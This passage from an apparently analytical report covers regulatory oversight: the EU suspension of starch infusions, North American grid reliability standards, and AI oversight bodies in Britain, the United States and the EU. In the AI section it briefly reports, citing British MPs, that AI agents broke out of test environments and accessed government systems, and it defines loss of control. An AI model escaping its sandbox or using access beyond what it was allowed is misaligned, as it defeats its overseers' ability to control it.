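About 24 percent of prescriptions broke the rules. The share ranged from under 6 percent in Germany to 94 percent in Belgium, although the Belgian figure comes from only two hospitals. One of them gave starch mostly during Caesarean sections, and interviews at five Belgian hospitals confirmed that this was common. The committee concluded that these doctors knew the rules and had chosen not to follow them, so more training would not help.

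More seriously, 122 of the 1,863 prescriptions, or 6.5 percent, went to patients whom the rules expressly excluded, such as those with sepsis or failing kidneys. One manufacturer estimated that about 680,000 patients a year received its starch. If the same share of them were excluded patients, roughly 44,000 people a year were getting starch despite the exclusion. This is a rough figure, since the manufacturer based its estimate on sales and the hospitals were not a random sample. The starch would not have harmed most of these patients, but it raised a risk that was already high.

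Nine members dissented when the committee voted for suspension in February 2022. They pointed out that misuse had fallen by more than half since the earlier studies, that the controls worked well in several countries, and that doctors now gave small doses for a short time. They also thought that some patients with severe blood loss might need starch. The committee replied that it could not identify a safe dose for vulnerable patients or any further control likely to work.

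This time, almost nine years after the committee first recommended suspension, the coordination group and the Commission both agreed. Countries could still delay the suspension by up to 18 months for public health reasons, according to EMA's *Hydroxyethyl-starch solutions for infusion recommended for suspension from the market* (2022).

The delay probably harmed some patients, but the 2018 controls, though a compromise, did some good. The committee warned against comparing the studies too closely, but the fall from about 70 percent to 24 percent is hard to explain by differences in method alone. The coordination group had kept starch on sale because it believed the controls would protect patients at risk, and by that standard they failed.

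### What the published counts leave out

In its first year, from July 2012, the committee opened 21 reviews of medicines or classes of medicine and issued 10 recommendations, according to CPHI Online's *Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee*. Such counts reveal little. Both starch reviews of 2013 began in that period, yet the product stayed on sale for nine more years despite a recommendation to suspend it. A large number of reviews could mean that the committee is vigilant or reviews small matters, or that medicines have become more dangerous. Withdrawals are too rare to be a better guide, as the American figures showed.

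Studies of signals have a similar limit. *Impact of literature reports on drug safety signals* examined signals that EMA assessed between January 2016 and September 2018, but only those that led to new product information, so it could not find harms that the committee missed.

The committee finds some harms much more easily than others. All the signals it identified for COVID-19 vaccines in 2021 came from traditional monitoring, mainly reports of individual patients, according to *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool*, an industry account. Statistical comparisons of reported cases with the number expected without vaccination produced some alerts, but further assessment confirmed none of them. Individual reports were as little use for starch, however, as they had been for Vioxx. Only nine came from Europe between 2019 and March 2021, none involving a death. The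 patients were already gravely ill, and kidney damage can appear long after the infusion, so doctors had little reason to suspect the starch.

Comparing Europe with the United States gives a slightly better idea of what the committee adds, though only for this one product. Wiedermann and Eisendle (2017), in *Comparison of hydroxyethyl starch regulatory summaries from the Food and Drug Administration*, found that both agencies warned in 2013 against using starch in critically ill patients, and that the European rules were generally stricter. FDA issued its warning without such a committee. Europe later suspended starch, while FDA kept it on sale with stronger warnings. Medical habits and the products also differed, so the committee may not explain why the agencies diverged.

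A comparison of Europe before and after 2012 would be even harder to interpret. The laws that created the committee also expanded the side effect database, let regulators require studies after approval, and introduced a black symbol for medicines under extra monitoring. Any improvement could be due to those changes.

### More weight, or only a more visible voice?

The committee has given late harms more weight in deciding what regulators must examine. It meets every month and has legal deadlines, and the 2010 law let EMA charge companies fees to pay for the work. In the simple two-task model, these arrangements separate safety work from the other task and also raise the reward for doing it.

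This independence has limits. Prescrire, in *European pharmacovigilance* (2014), credited Parliament with strengthening the committee but complained that the EU was leaving safety work to drug companies. The starch case partly supports this complaint, because the manufacturers ran both the controls on supply and the study of whether those controls worked. But the study's unfavourable results led to the suspension, so the manufacturers' involvement did not hide the problem in this case.

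The committee's influence on final decisions is harder to establish. The coordination group reversed its vote in 2018 after the Commission intervened, even though the committee's advice had not changed. In 2022 the group followed the committee's advice, but by then it also had evidence that its own solution had failed. That evidence came from a study that regulators had the power to order, and the FDA gained that power in 2007 without a separate committee. The committee's public recommendations probably made the issue harder to forget, but the study seems to have mattered more.

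The starch case also does not show how the approval committee responds when the safety committee criticises a medicine it had recommended, because starch had only national licences and the case never went to the approval committee. The national agencies were in much the same position, though, because they had licensed starch themselves. In June 2018 a majority of the group that represented them voted to keep it on sale.

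## Blackouts, solar storms and cyberattacks: the regulators of the North American grid

On the North American electricity grid, a government agency can demand a safety rule, but it has to wait for an organisation close to the industry to write it. The two bodies have had to deal with blackouts, which recur every few years, and with hazards no modern grid has been through, such as an extreme solar storm or a nuclear burst above the atmosphere.

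### Who orders the rules and who writes them

On August 14, 2003, high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut down. A software fault had silenced the alarms in the local utility's control room, so its operators did not notice that the problem was getting worse. The failure spread across eight US states and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power. The industry already had rules on trimming trees and monitoring lines, but they were voluntary, and the body that wrote them, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), could not fine companies for ignoring them.

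American and Canadian investigators recommended making the rules compulsory, and Congress did so in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The section required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify one organisation to write reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. FERC chose NERC in 2006, and the first 83 standards became binding in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

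According to FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), the commission can order NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter and set a deadline. It can then approve the result or send it back, but it cannot write a standard itself. One reason for this arrangement is that the grid crosses the border, and Canadian provinces were unlikely to accept rules written by an American agency.

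Inside NERC, a team drawn mostly from the industry drafts the standard, collects comments and puts it to a ballot. Voters belong to segments, such as transmission owners, generators and large electricity users. A company and its affiliates share one vote in each segment, according to NERC (2026). Three-quarters of the registered voters must take part, and two-thirds of the weighted vote must be in favour. Segments have equal weight, except that those with fewer than ten voters count for less. NERC's trustees, who are independent of the industry, then adopt the standard and file it with FERC.

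Equal weighting stops the group with the most members from winning by numbers alone, and individual members do lose votes. NYSRC's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026) records that New York's reliability council voted against a revised rule on how solar and wind plants must behave during disturbances. The rule passed in July 2026 with 88 percent approval. But most segments consist of companies that would have to pay for a new rule, so industry voting is an obvious possible cause when a rule comes late.

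### Solar storms, from Quebec in 1989 to the order of 2013

On March 13, 1989, a solar storm brought down Quebec's grid in about 90 seconds, and six million people lost power for about nine hours. Such a storm begins when the sun ejects charged particles, which reach the earth 17 to 96 hours later and disturb its magnetic field. The disturbance creates a weak electric field along the ground, a few volts per kilometre. Over a long power line the voltage adds up and drives a nearly steady current into the grid through the transformers' ground connections.

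Transformers are designed for alternating current. The steady current saturates the iron core during half of each cycle, so the transformer draws extra reactive power, which the grid needs to maintain its voltage. The transformer can also overheat and distort the current, which may cause protective equipment to disconnect unnecessarily. If this happens in many places at once, the voltage can collapse.

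The United States had no binding rule on solar storms for more than two decades after the Quebec blackout, though FERC did not have the power to demand one until 2006. Many companies did little voluntarily. In a 2013 survey by members of Congress Edward Markey and Henry Waxman, 12 of 36 investor-owned utilities said they had taken specific measures against these storms.

Experts disagreed about how bad a severe solar storm would be. A 2010 study for Oak Ridge National Laboratory concluded that such a storm could destroy many large transformers, which take a long time to replace. NERC's 2012 report concluded that the most likely worst case was a sudden voltage collapse, after which power would return much sooner. At a conference in April 2012, a speaker for the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, said it was "premature" to decide on mandatory rules before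 the studies were complete.

FERC ordered a standard anyway in May 2013. It reasoned in *Reliability Standards for Geomagnetic Disturbances* (2013) that even the milder forecast, a widespread blackout without lasting damage, justified action. It therefore did not need to settle the dispute.

The order gave NERC six months to propose operating procedures and 18 months to propose rules for assessing and protecting equipment. FERC approved the procedures in its *Reliability Standard for Geomagnetic Disturbance Operations* (2014). Each transmission operator must have a plan stating how it receives space weather forecasts and what it will do under different conditions. A regional coordinator checks that the plans do not clash, as they would if one company intended to switch off a line that its neighbour was relying on.

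The Foundation for Resilient Societies, a campaign group, objected that the procedures ignored transformers at or below 200 kilovolts. FERC replied in its rehearing order of October 2014 that NERC's modelling showed little difference when planners left those transformers out. It also repeated that companies would not be strictly liable for a storm of unforeseen severity.

### The benchmark storm

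The second stage produced a standard that FERC approved in September 2016. Planners must test their part of the grid every five years against a benchmark storm, the worst that NERC expects in a century. The storm's peak electric field is 8 volts per kilometre at Quebec's latitude and on Quebec's type of rock. Planners multiply this by a factor between 0.1 and 1 for their latitude, and by another between 0.21 and 1.17 for how well the local ground conducts electricity.

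In a simplified example, a line is 200 kilometres long and the current meets a total resistance of 8 ohms in each of its three phases. Owners must check a transformer for overheating if the benchmark storm would drive at least 75 amps per phase through it.

| Local electric field | Voltage along the line | Current per phase | Overheating check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 volts per km | 400 volts | 50 amps | No |
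| 4 volts per km | 800 volts | 100 amps | Yes |
| 8 volts per km | 1,600 volts | 200 amps | Yes |

If the assessment shows that the voltage could collapse, planners must write a corrective plan. The plan might include changing equipment, installing devices that block the current, or adopting new operating procedures.

Much of FERC's *Reliability Standard for Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events* (2016) concerns the dispute over whether the benchmark was too mild. NERC had calculated the benchmark of 8 volts per kilometre from instruments in northern Europe, averaging the readings over squares 500 kilometres wide. It defended the averaging by arguing that a peak affects only a small area and that a grid collapses because of what happens across a whole region. A paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory used the same instruments without averaging and got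 one-in-a-century values between 8.4 and 16.6 volts per kilometre, with a mean of 13.2. NERC's 2012 report had cited 20 volts per kilometre.

The records covered only 1993 to 2013. If a storm has a 1 percent chance of striking in any year, there is an 82 percent chance that a 20-year record contains none, so any benchmark drawn from that record is an extrapolation. Some critics wanted to use the larger storms of 1859 or 1921 instead, but they disagreed about how strong those had been. David Roodman, a researcher who had examined the risk independently, thought NERC's figure was cautious enough for most of the country, but wanted planners to test many different storms.

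The Los Alamos criticism of the latitude factors was more serious. For the strongest storms on record, the factors were as much as two or three times too low at some latitudes, and the paper suggested doubling them as a precaution. In the example above, that would turn 2 volts per kilometre into 4 and bring the transformer within the rule. But one of the paper's two authors advised FERC to adopt NERC's analysis and refine it later.

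FERC approved the standard, because rejecting it would have left no requirement at all, but gave NERC 18 months to submit a revised version that did not rely solely on averages. FERC's *Geomagnetic Disturbance Reliability Standard* (2018) approved the revision, which added a second test storm, with an electric field of 12 volts per kilometre, to account for local peaks. Companies now had one year to write a corrective plan, two years to finish fixes that needed no new hardware and four years for those that did.

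NERC had required companies only to consider fixes for weaknesses that the second storm revealed. It argued that compulsory fixes would in effect replace the benchmark with a less certain one. FERC overruled NERC because it saw no technical obstacle to compulsory fixes and because relevant research would finish before the new version was due. FERC also stopped companies from extending deadlines without permission.

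The benchmark was a defensible starting point, but it may still be too mild in the middle latitudes, and even the second storm is weaker than the Los Alamos average. The timetable is also slow. The first full assessments were due at the start of 2023, so some hardware need not be in place until about 2028. In May 2024 the strongest storm in two decades caused no blackout in North America, which is only mildly reassuring because that storm was weaker than the benchmark.

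### Why there is no standard for a nuclear pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes hundreds of kilometres up produces an electromagnetic pulse in three parts. The first lasts less than a millionth of a second and can damage electronics. The second resembles lightning, and the third drives currents into long lines for minutes, much as a solar storm does. In 1962 an American test over the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away.

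Congress created a commission on the threat from electromagnetic pulses. The commission warned of very long blackouts in its 2004 and 2008 reports, and Congress later revived it. In 2015 Congress gave the energy secretary power to issue emergency orders to grid companies if the president declares a grid emergency, a term that covers pulses. In March 2019 President Trump signed an executive order telling departments to study the threat, test equipment and plan. None of these measures required utilities to shield their equipment.

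FERC treated nuclear electromagnetic pulse as outside the scope of its 2013 solar storm order, and did the same a year later. The solar rules give some protection against the third part of the pulse, but the commission that studied the threat recommended planning for 85 volts per kilometre, more than ten times NERC's benchmark. The rules give no protection against the first part, because that would require shielding relays and control systems in thousands of substations.

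FERC had acted on solar storms despite scientific doubt, so such doubt alone does not explain why there is no standard for electromagnetic pulses. A pulse attack would be an act of war, so utilities can reasonably argue that the military should prevent it and taxpayers should pay for protection. Nobody can estimate a one-in-a-century attack from past records, and the best data on weapons are secret, which makes them hard to use when a standard is put to an open ballot. The utilities' research institute also reported in 2019 that one burst might black out a region but would damage few large transformers. The utilities fund the institute and would have to pay for the shielding, but outsiders could not easily refute the finding without the secret data.

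### Cold weather and the 2021 Texas blackout

Cold weather has repeatedly knocked out power stations in Texas. In February 2011 instruments and pipes froze, and about 3.2 million customers lost power in rolling blackouts. FERC and NERC investigated together and published 32 recommendations that August, including insulating and heating exposed equipment and inspecting it before each winter. The investigators noted that Texas plants had received similar advice after a freeze in 1989 and that many had not kept following it.

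None of the recommendations was binding. FERC did not use its power to order a standard. NERC published a voluntary guideline, and Texas told its utility commission to review plants' emergency plans but set no minimum level of protection. After another cold spell in 2018, FERC and NERC staff called for compulsory rules, and NERC began to draft them.

The drafting was still under way in February 2021, when a longer and colder storm hit Texas. The grid operator had to cut off as much as 20,000 megawatts of demand, and more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some of them for days. The state counted 246 deaths. That November, investigators attributed about 44 percent of the generators' failures to freezing and another 31 percent to trouble with fuel supplies. In about four out of five failures from freezing, the temperature was above the lowest that the owner had said the plant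 could withstand.

FERC approved the first standards in August 2021. They required generators to have cold weather plans, but included little on the temperatures at which a plant had to be able to run. Stricter rules followed in February 2023, though FERC found their exemptions too vague and their timetable too long. In February 2024, according to Troutman Energy Report's *NERC News*, FERC approved two more standards, on emergency operations and on planning.

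That June FERC ordered NERC to tighten the generators' rule again. This time the industry did not approve the new version in its ballots, so NERC's trustees used a special power in their own rules to send it to FERC anyway, as RTO Insider's *NERC Board Approves Cold Weather Standard* reported. FERC approved it in September 2025.

Texas moved faster than the federal system. Its legislature required power plants to prepare for winter in June 2021, and the state's utility commission had a first rule in place that October. The Texas grid had no ordered blackouts during the cold spells of January 2024 and January 2025, although neither was as severe in the state as the one in 2021.

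Many power stations lost their gas supply in 2021 because wells and processing plants had frozen or lost electricity. NERC still has no authority over gas producers, and no equivalent body writes reliability standards for them.

### Cyberattacks and the wall around the information centre

Congress included cybersecurity in the 2005 law, and FERC approved the first eight cybersecurity standards in January 2008. No cyberattack is known to have caused a blackout in North America, though hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015. NERC revises these standards often. The agenda for its trustees' meeting in summer 2026 included new versions of the standards on physical security and on watching for intruders inside companies' networks (NERC, 2026).

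Companies need to admit their failings for the rules to be enforced, and to share details of attacks quickly so that others can be warned. These aims conflict because a company that reports a break-in may reveal that it broke a rule, and the fines can be large. In 2019 NERC sought $10 million from one utility group for 127 violations.

NERC runs the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center, set up in 1999, which collects reports of attacks and sends out warnings. The centre's staff are kept apart from NERC's enforcement staff and may not pass on what companies tell them.

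Evidence on whether companies report incidents is mixed. The centre received about 2,800 reports of gunfire, vandalism and other physical incidents in 2023, only about 3 percent of which had disrupted power. Utilities have little reason to hide such incidents, because they are plainly the victims. Many of the largest utilities also belong to a programme in which sensors send data from their networks for analysis. Its members serve about three-quarters of customers in the continental United States, and it works partly because nobody has to decide to report each incident.

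Compulsory reports of cyber incidents looked much less convincing. FERC noted in 2018 that companies had filed none in 2015 or 2016, although a federal response team had handled 59 incidents in the energy sector in 2016. Companies may still have been following the rule, because it covered only attacks that had disrupted important functions, and the energy sector includes oil and gas. FERC ordered a broader rule, and since 2021 companies have also had to report some attempted attacks. The centre's separation from enforcement probably encourages voluntary sharing, but there is no good count of the attacks that companies don't report.

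FERC has a similar split. In 2012 it created an Office of Energy Infrastructure Security, separate from the staff who review standards. The office briefs companies on threats, shares secret intelligence with them and helps them assess their weaknesses, but it cannot order repairs. Its assessments are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the companies fix.

Utilities have a poor record of following voluntary advice. When Markey and Waxman asked them about Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacks industrial equipment, 91 percent of investor-owned utilities reported following the compulsory measures, but only 21 percent reported following the voluntary ones.

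Compulsory rules against physical attack came quickly. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. In March 2014, FERC ordered NERC to produce a standard within 90 days. NERC drafted it, passed it in a ballot and filed it in May, and FERC approved it in November.

### Data centres that leave the grid all at once

In July 2024 a faulty device on a power line in northern Virginia made the voltage dip six times in less than a minute and a half. Data centres there had backup systems that counted the dips. After three within a minute, the systems switched the centres to batteries and generators until someone reconnected them to the grid. Demand fell suddenly by about 1,500 megawatts. Nobody lost power, but a sudden drop in demand raises the voltage and frequency, and a big enough drop could damage equipment or make power stations disconnect.

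Computing can also cause swings in demand without any fault on the grid. Training an AI model makes thousands of chips start and pause together. According to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid*, scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI warned in 2025 that these swings can "cause physical damage" to the grid.

NERC's early steps, listed in its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), were mostly studies and advice. It set up a task force in August 2024 and recommended precautions in September 2025. On May 4 it issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which acknowledged that companies' replies had shown they generally lacked adequate procedures. The alert set out seven "essential actions" and required companies to answer 33 questions about them by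 August 3. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) points out, however, that NERC could not penalise anyone for failing to carry out the actions.

On July 16, 2026, FERC ordered NERC to file binding standards by December 31. NERC had already promised to do so, but the commission wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable offered. Six days later, 3,800 megawatts dropped off the grid in northern Virginia, the largest such event in the history of PJM, the regional grid operator, according to *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026). It was about two and a half times the size of the 2024 event.

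The standards passed their final industry ballot by mid-October. They would apply to computing sites of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above, according to Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026). Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November. NERC must also describe its plans for a second set of standards by March 1, 2027.

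FERC is also under pressure to get data centres connected faster. In October 2025 the Energy Department directed it to consider rules for connecting large loads, according to Baker Donelson's *Speed to Power*. In June 2026 FERC gave six regional grid operators 60 days to justify their existing terms for these customers or propose new ones. This resembles the combination of roles that Carrigan found most damaging, in which an agency both supports and restrains the same target. The division of oversight between FERC and NERC may soften the conflict, since NERC's engineers write the safety rules and have no duty to speed up connections.

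### Rarity, cost or industry voting?

| Hazard | Early warning | Government's response | First binding standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar storm | Quebec blackout, March 1989 | FERC order, May 2013 | June 2014 for procedures, September 2016 for assessments; tightened in November 2018 |
| Nuclear pulse | Test over the Pacific, 1962 | Commission reports, 2004 and 2008; executive order, March 2019 | None |
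| Cold weather | Texas blackouts, 1989 and February 2011 | Recommendations, August 2011 and November 2021 | August 2021; stronger versions in 2023, 2024 and 2025 |
| Cyberattack | No blackout in North America | Named in the law of 2005 | January 2008 |
| Physical attack | California substation, April 2013 | FERC order, March 2014 | November 2014 |
| Data centres | Virginia, July 2024 | FERC order, July 2026 | Filed in November 2026, awaiting approval |

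The first cold weather standard for the grid came seven years after the first one for solar storms, so regulators took longer to address a present harm than a speculative one. Rarity is a weak explanation for the delay, because freezing weather had blacked out parts of Texas twice by 2011. FERC also approved standards against cyberattacks before any had caused a blackout in North America.

Cost explains more, particularly who would pay. The first solar storm rule required only written procedures, and FERC confirmed in 2016 that companies could recover the reasonable costs of the second. Transmission owners usually can, because regulators set their prices. Generators in Texas sell power in a competitive market, so an owner who paid to insulate a plant could not count on getting the money back. Shielding the grid against a nuclear pulse would also be expensive, and there is no agreement on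 whether customers or taxpayers should pay.

Industry voting affected the strength of the rules more clearly than their timing. NERC had to revise its solar storm standard twice before it required companies to fix the weaknesses that local peaks revealed, and it had to correct the cold weather rule repeatedly. But when FERC set a deadline, the ballots caused little delay. The standard on physical attack went from order to approval in eight months, and the one on data centres went from order to filing in about four.

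The clearest difference between the hazards is whether FERC gave an order. It gave one for solar storms in 2013 but only made recommendations for cold weather in 2011. In the two-task model, such an order raises the reward for neglected work, and this one also set a deadline. Cost may still have mattered, since the commission may have held back where it expected the most resistance from industry. Orders also did not always get quick results, as the cold weather ballots showed.

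Those ballots and a similar struggle over solar and wind plants led NERC's trustees to set up a task force on its procedures in February 2025, according to Henry's *Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Task Force*. Mitchell explains in *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* that the trustees accepted the task force's proposals a year later, including a twice-yearly ranking of which standards to write first. The industry then had to vote on the changes to its voting system, in a ballot that Texas RE, NERC's regional partner in Texas, listed for October 16 to 26, 2026. A regular ranking might have put winter preparation on the agenda sooner after 2011, if the companies doing the ranking had been willing to place it near the top.

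## AI oversight bodies in 2026 and how they divide their work

NERC's draft standards for data centres deal with the electricity AI uses, while other bodies, most of them set up since 2023, deal with what AI systems do. Much of their work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The present harms include fraud, biased hiring software and the suicides of teenagers whose families blame companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner. The speculative harms include an epidemic started by someone who designed a virus with a model's help, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it.

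Loss of control has begun to look less speculative. AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) have broken out of test environments and accessed government systems, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government opened the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during an international summit at Bletchley Park. The institute was to explore every risk, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the extreme possibility of humanity losing control of AI. On paper, one body therefore covered both present and speculative harms.

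In February 2025 UK ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It kept its work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and gained a joint team with the Home Office to research the use of AI in crimes such as fraud and the production of child abuse images. Those crimes are already happening, so the change separated security from other concerns, rather than separating speculative harms from present ones.

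Bias remained the job of regulators that already had laws to enforce. The Equality and Human Rights Commission deals with discrimination, the Information Commissioner's Office with personal data, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, with illegal and harmful material online. The institute still did some work on social questions, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 included a survey in which about a third of British respondents had used AI for emotional support or company.

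Companion chatbots exposed a gap between these regulators. Ofcom explained early in 2026 that its online safety powers cover a chatbot that lets users share material with each other, searches the web or can produce pornography. They might not cover an app that only talks to its one user. Ministers promised in February 2026 to close the gap. Weed resistance in the United States had similarly fallen into a gap between agencies, but the British government noticed its problem within a few years rather than two decades.

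The AI Security Institute has no legal powers and tests models with companies' permission. It is a research organisation within the science department, according to the page carrying de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised its expertise but listed ten gaps in the British system. Nobody can require a company to hand over a model before release, report an incident or halt a release. The FDA was in a stronger position before 2007 because it could threaten to withdraw a drug while negotiating over its label.

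The British institute is much better funded than its American counterpart. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. That implies a British budget of roughly $80 million, or £60 million. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million and set aside £100 million for a new laboratory to guard against biological threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The £120 million is about 16 times the American centre's annual budget.

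The institute is less independent than a regulator with its own statute. The science department also promotes the AI industry, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) put the safety money in the same package as help for British AI firms. The institute's vice-chair, Jade Leung, also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her advisory role gives the institute access to the centre of government, but it could also make public criticism of ministers awkward.

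### The American centre

The US institute opened at almost the same time as the British one, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. NIST writes guidance and voluntary standards but does not regulate. Its 2024 guidance on generative AI listed 12 risks, including biological weapons, invented facts, bias and emotional attachment to a machine.

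In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre has since changed its name again to match President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* describes how the centre, now known as CAISSI, makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list does not include bias, invented facts, emotional attachment or loss of control. The word "demonstrable" needs some interpretation, because testers can show that a model has the knowledge to help cause an epidemic, but nobody has demonstrated an AI-assisted epidemic.

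CAISI must also oppose foreign regulation that it considers burdensome to American companies, and help the United States dominate international standards. In slides from March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: adoption of AI at home, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries. The centre's work therefore combines support and restraint, the mixture that Carrigan found most damaging.

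The centre has also struggled to keep a leader. In April 2026 the government dismissed a new director within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's head, Arvind Raman, became acting director, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would answer to the White House science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November, according to ABC News, staff were informally reporting to the White House. Critics feared that officials might soften findings to suit the industry, while others expected the move to bring more influence and perhaps more money.

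The change may also have made the centre's work harder to see. In August, Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain models performed. The centre still publishes some work. NIST lists new advice on handling incidents during the training and testing of AI, and a draft guide to measuring how much a model helps someone do harm, open for comment until February 22, 2027. The incident advice suggests that loss of control still gets some attention, although it is not on the official list. The assessments NIST has featured cover models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, so outsiders can learn little from them about American models.

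The centre also has no basis in law. A House committee advanced a bill to give it one in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Britain's commission on agricultural biotechnology had no legal basis either, and ministers closed it with little difficulty.

### Voluntary testing and the Super Intelligence Force

CAISI signed more testing agreements in 2026, adding Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. By then the government had a more pressing reason for tests, since Anthropic had restricted its Mythos Preview model in April because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

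Trump signed an executive order on June 2. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented it mainly as a way to defend government computers and critical infrastructure. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days to create a secret test of models' hacking abilities, with a threshold for closer attention, and to design a voluntary scheme for developers to submit their models. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or clearance before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

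Officials finished the scheme in August, roughly on time, but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system and complained that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, also describe companies as needing approval in practice. If these accounts are right, the federal government has more power over frontier models than its orders state. But companies have no published standard to meet, and outsiders cannot check whether officials apply the same test to every company.

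In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point agreement with the White House that relies on internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a self-regulatory plan. On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy. ABC News reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead the task force and that it would answer to the president and the chief of staff. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, identified Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as joint head.

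The task force's chairs and company leaders agreed on December 3 to deadlines for the four goals, which remain nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and meet January dates for control standards and reviews by their boards. An audit that the company commissions is a weaker check than an outside monitor, because the company chooses and pays the auditor. The task force also has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026). If that period began with the announcement, it ends on February 1, 2027.

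### Who handles harm to consumers in the United States

Oversight of companion chatbots falls mainly to the FTC, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. Its budget of roughly $400 million a year is far larger than CAISI's, but it also has to cover work ranging from mergers to telephone scams. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children. The orders are part of a study and do not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

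In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases over deceptive uses of AI or deceptive claims about it. In December 2025, under new leadership, it cancelled its order against one of the five, Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, because it considered the order an unjustified burden on innovation. The reversal came under a new administration that wanted lighter regulation, so politics explains it better than competition from work on speculative harms.

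State attorneys general have taken on some of the oversight. They can sue under general consumer law, as the FTC does, so they don't need a new agency to start a case. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI, accusing it of endangering children.

### The European Union's AI Office and national authorities

The EU covers both present and speculative harms in one law, the AI Act of 2024, and divides its enforcement. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most uses of AI, including software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan.

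The AI Office pays most attention to models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely because of the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, guard it against theft and report serious incidents.

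That definition could cover almost anything, but the code of practice that independent experts drew up in 2025 names four risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the law.

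Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No other body described here has such a clear legal power to take a general-purpose model off the market. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but this overstates the number of supervisors because the staff also fund research and promote European AI. The Commission pays for the office from EU programmes.

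The timetable for the Act's main duties is as follows:

| Date | What begins to apply | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring and manipulation that causes serious harm | National authorities |
| August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models | AI Office, with power to fine from August 2026 |
| August 2026 | Duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine | National authorities |
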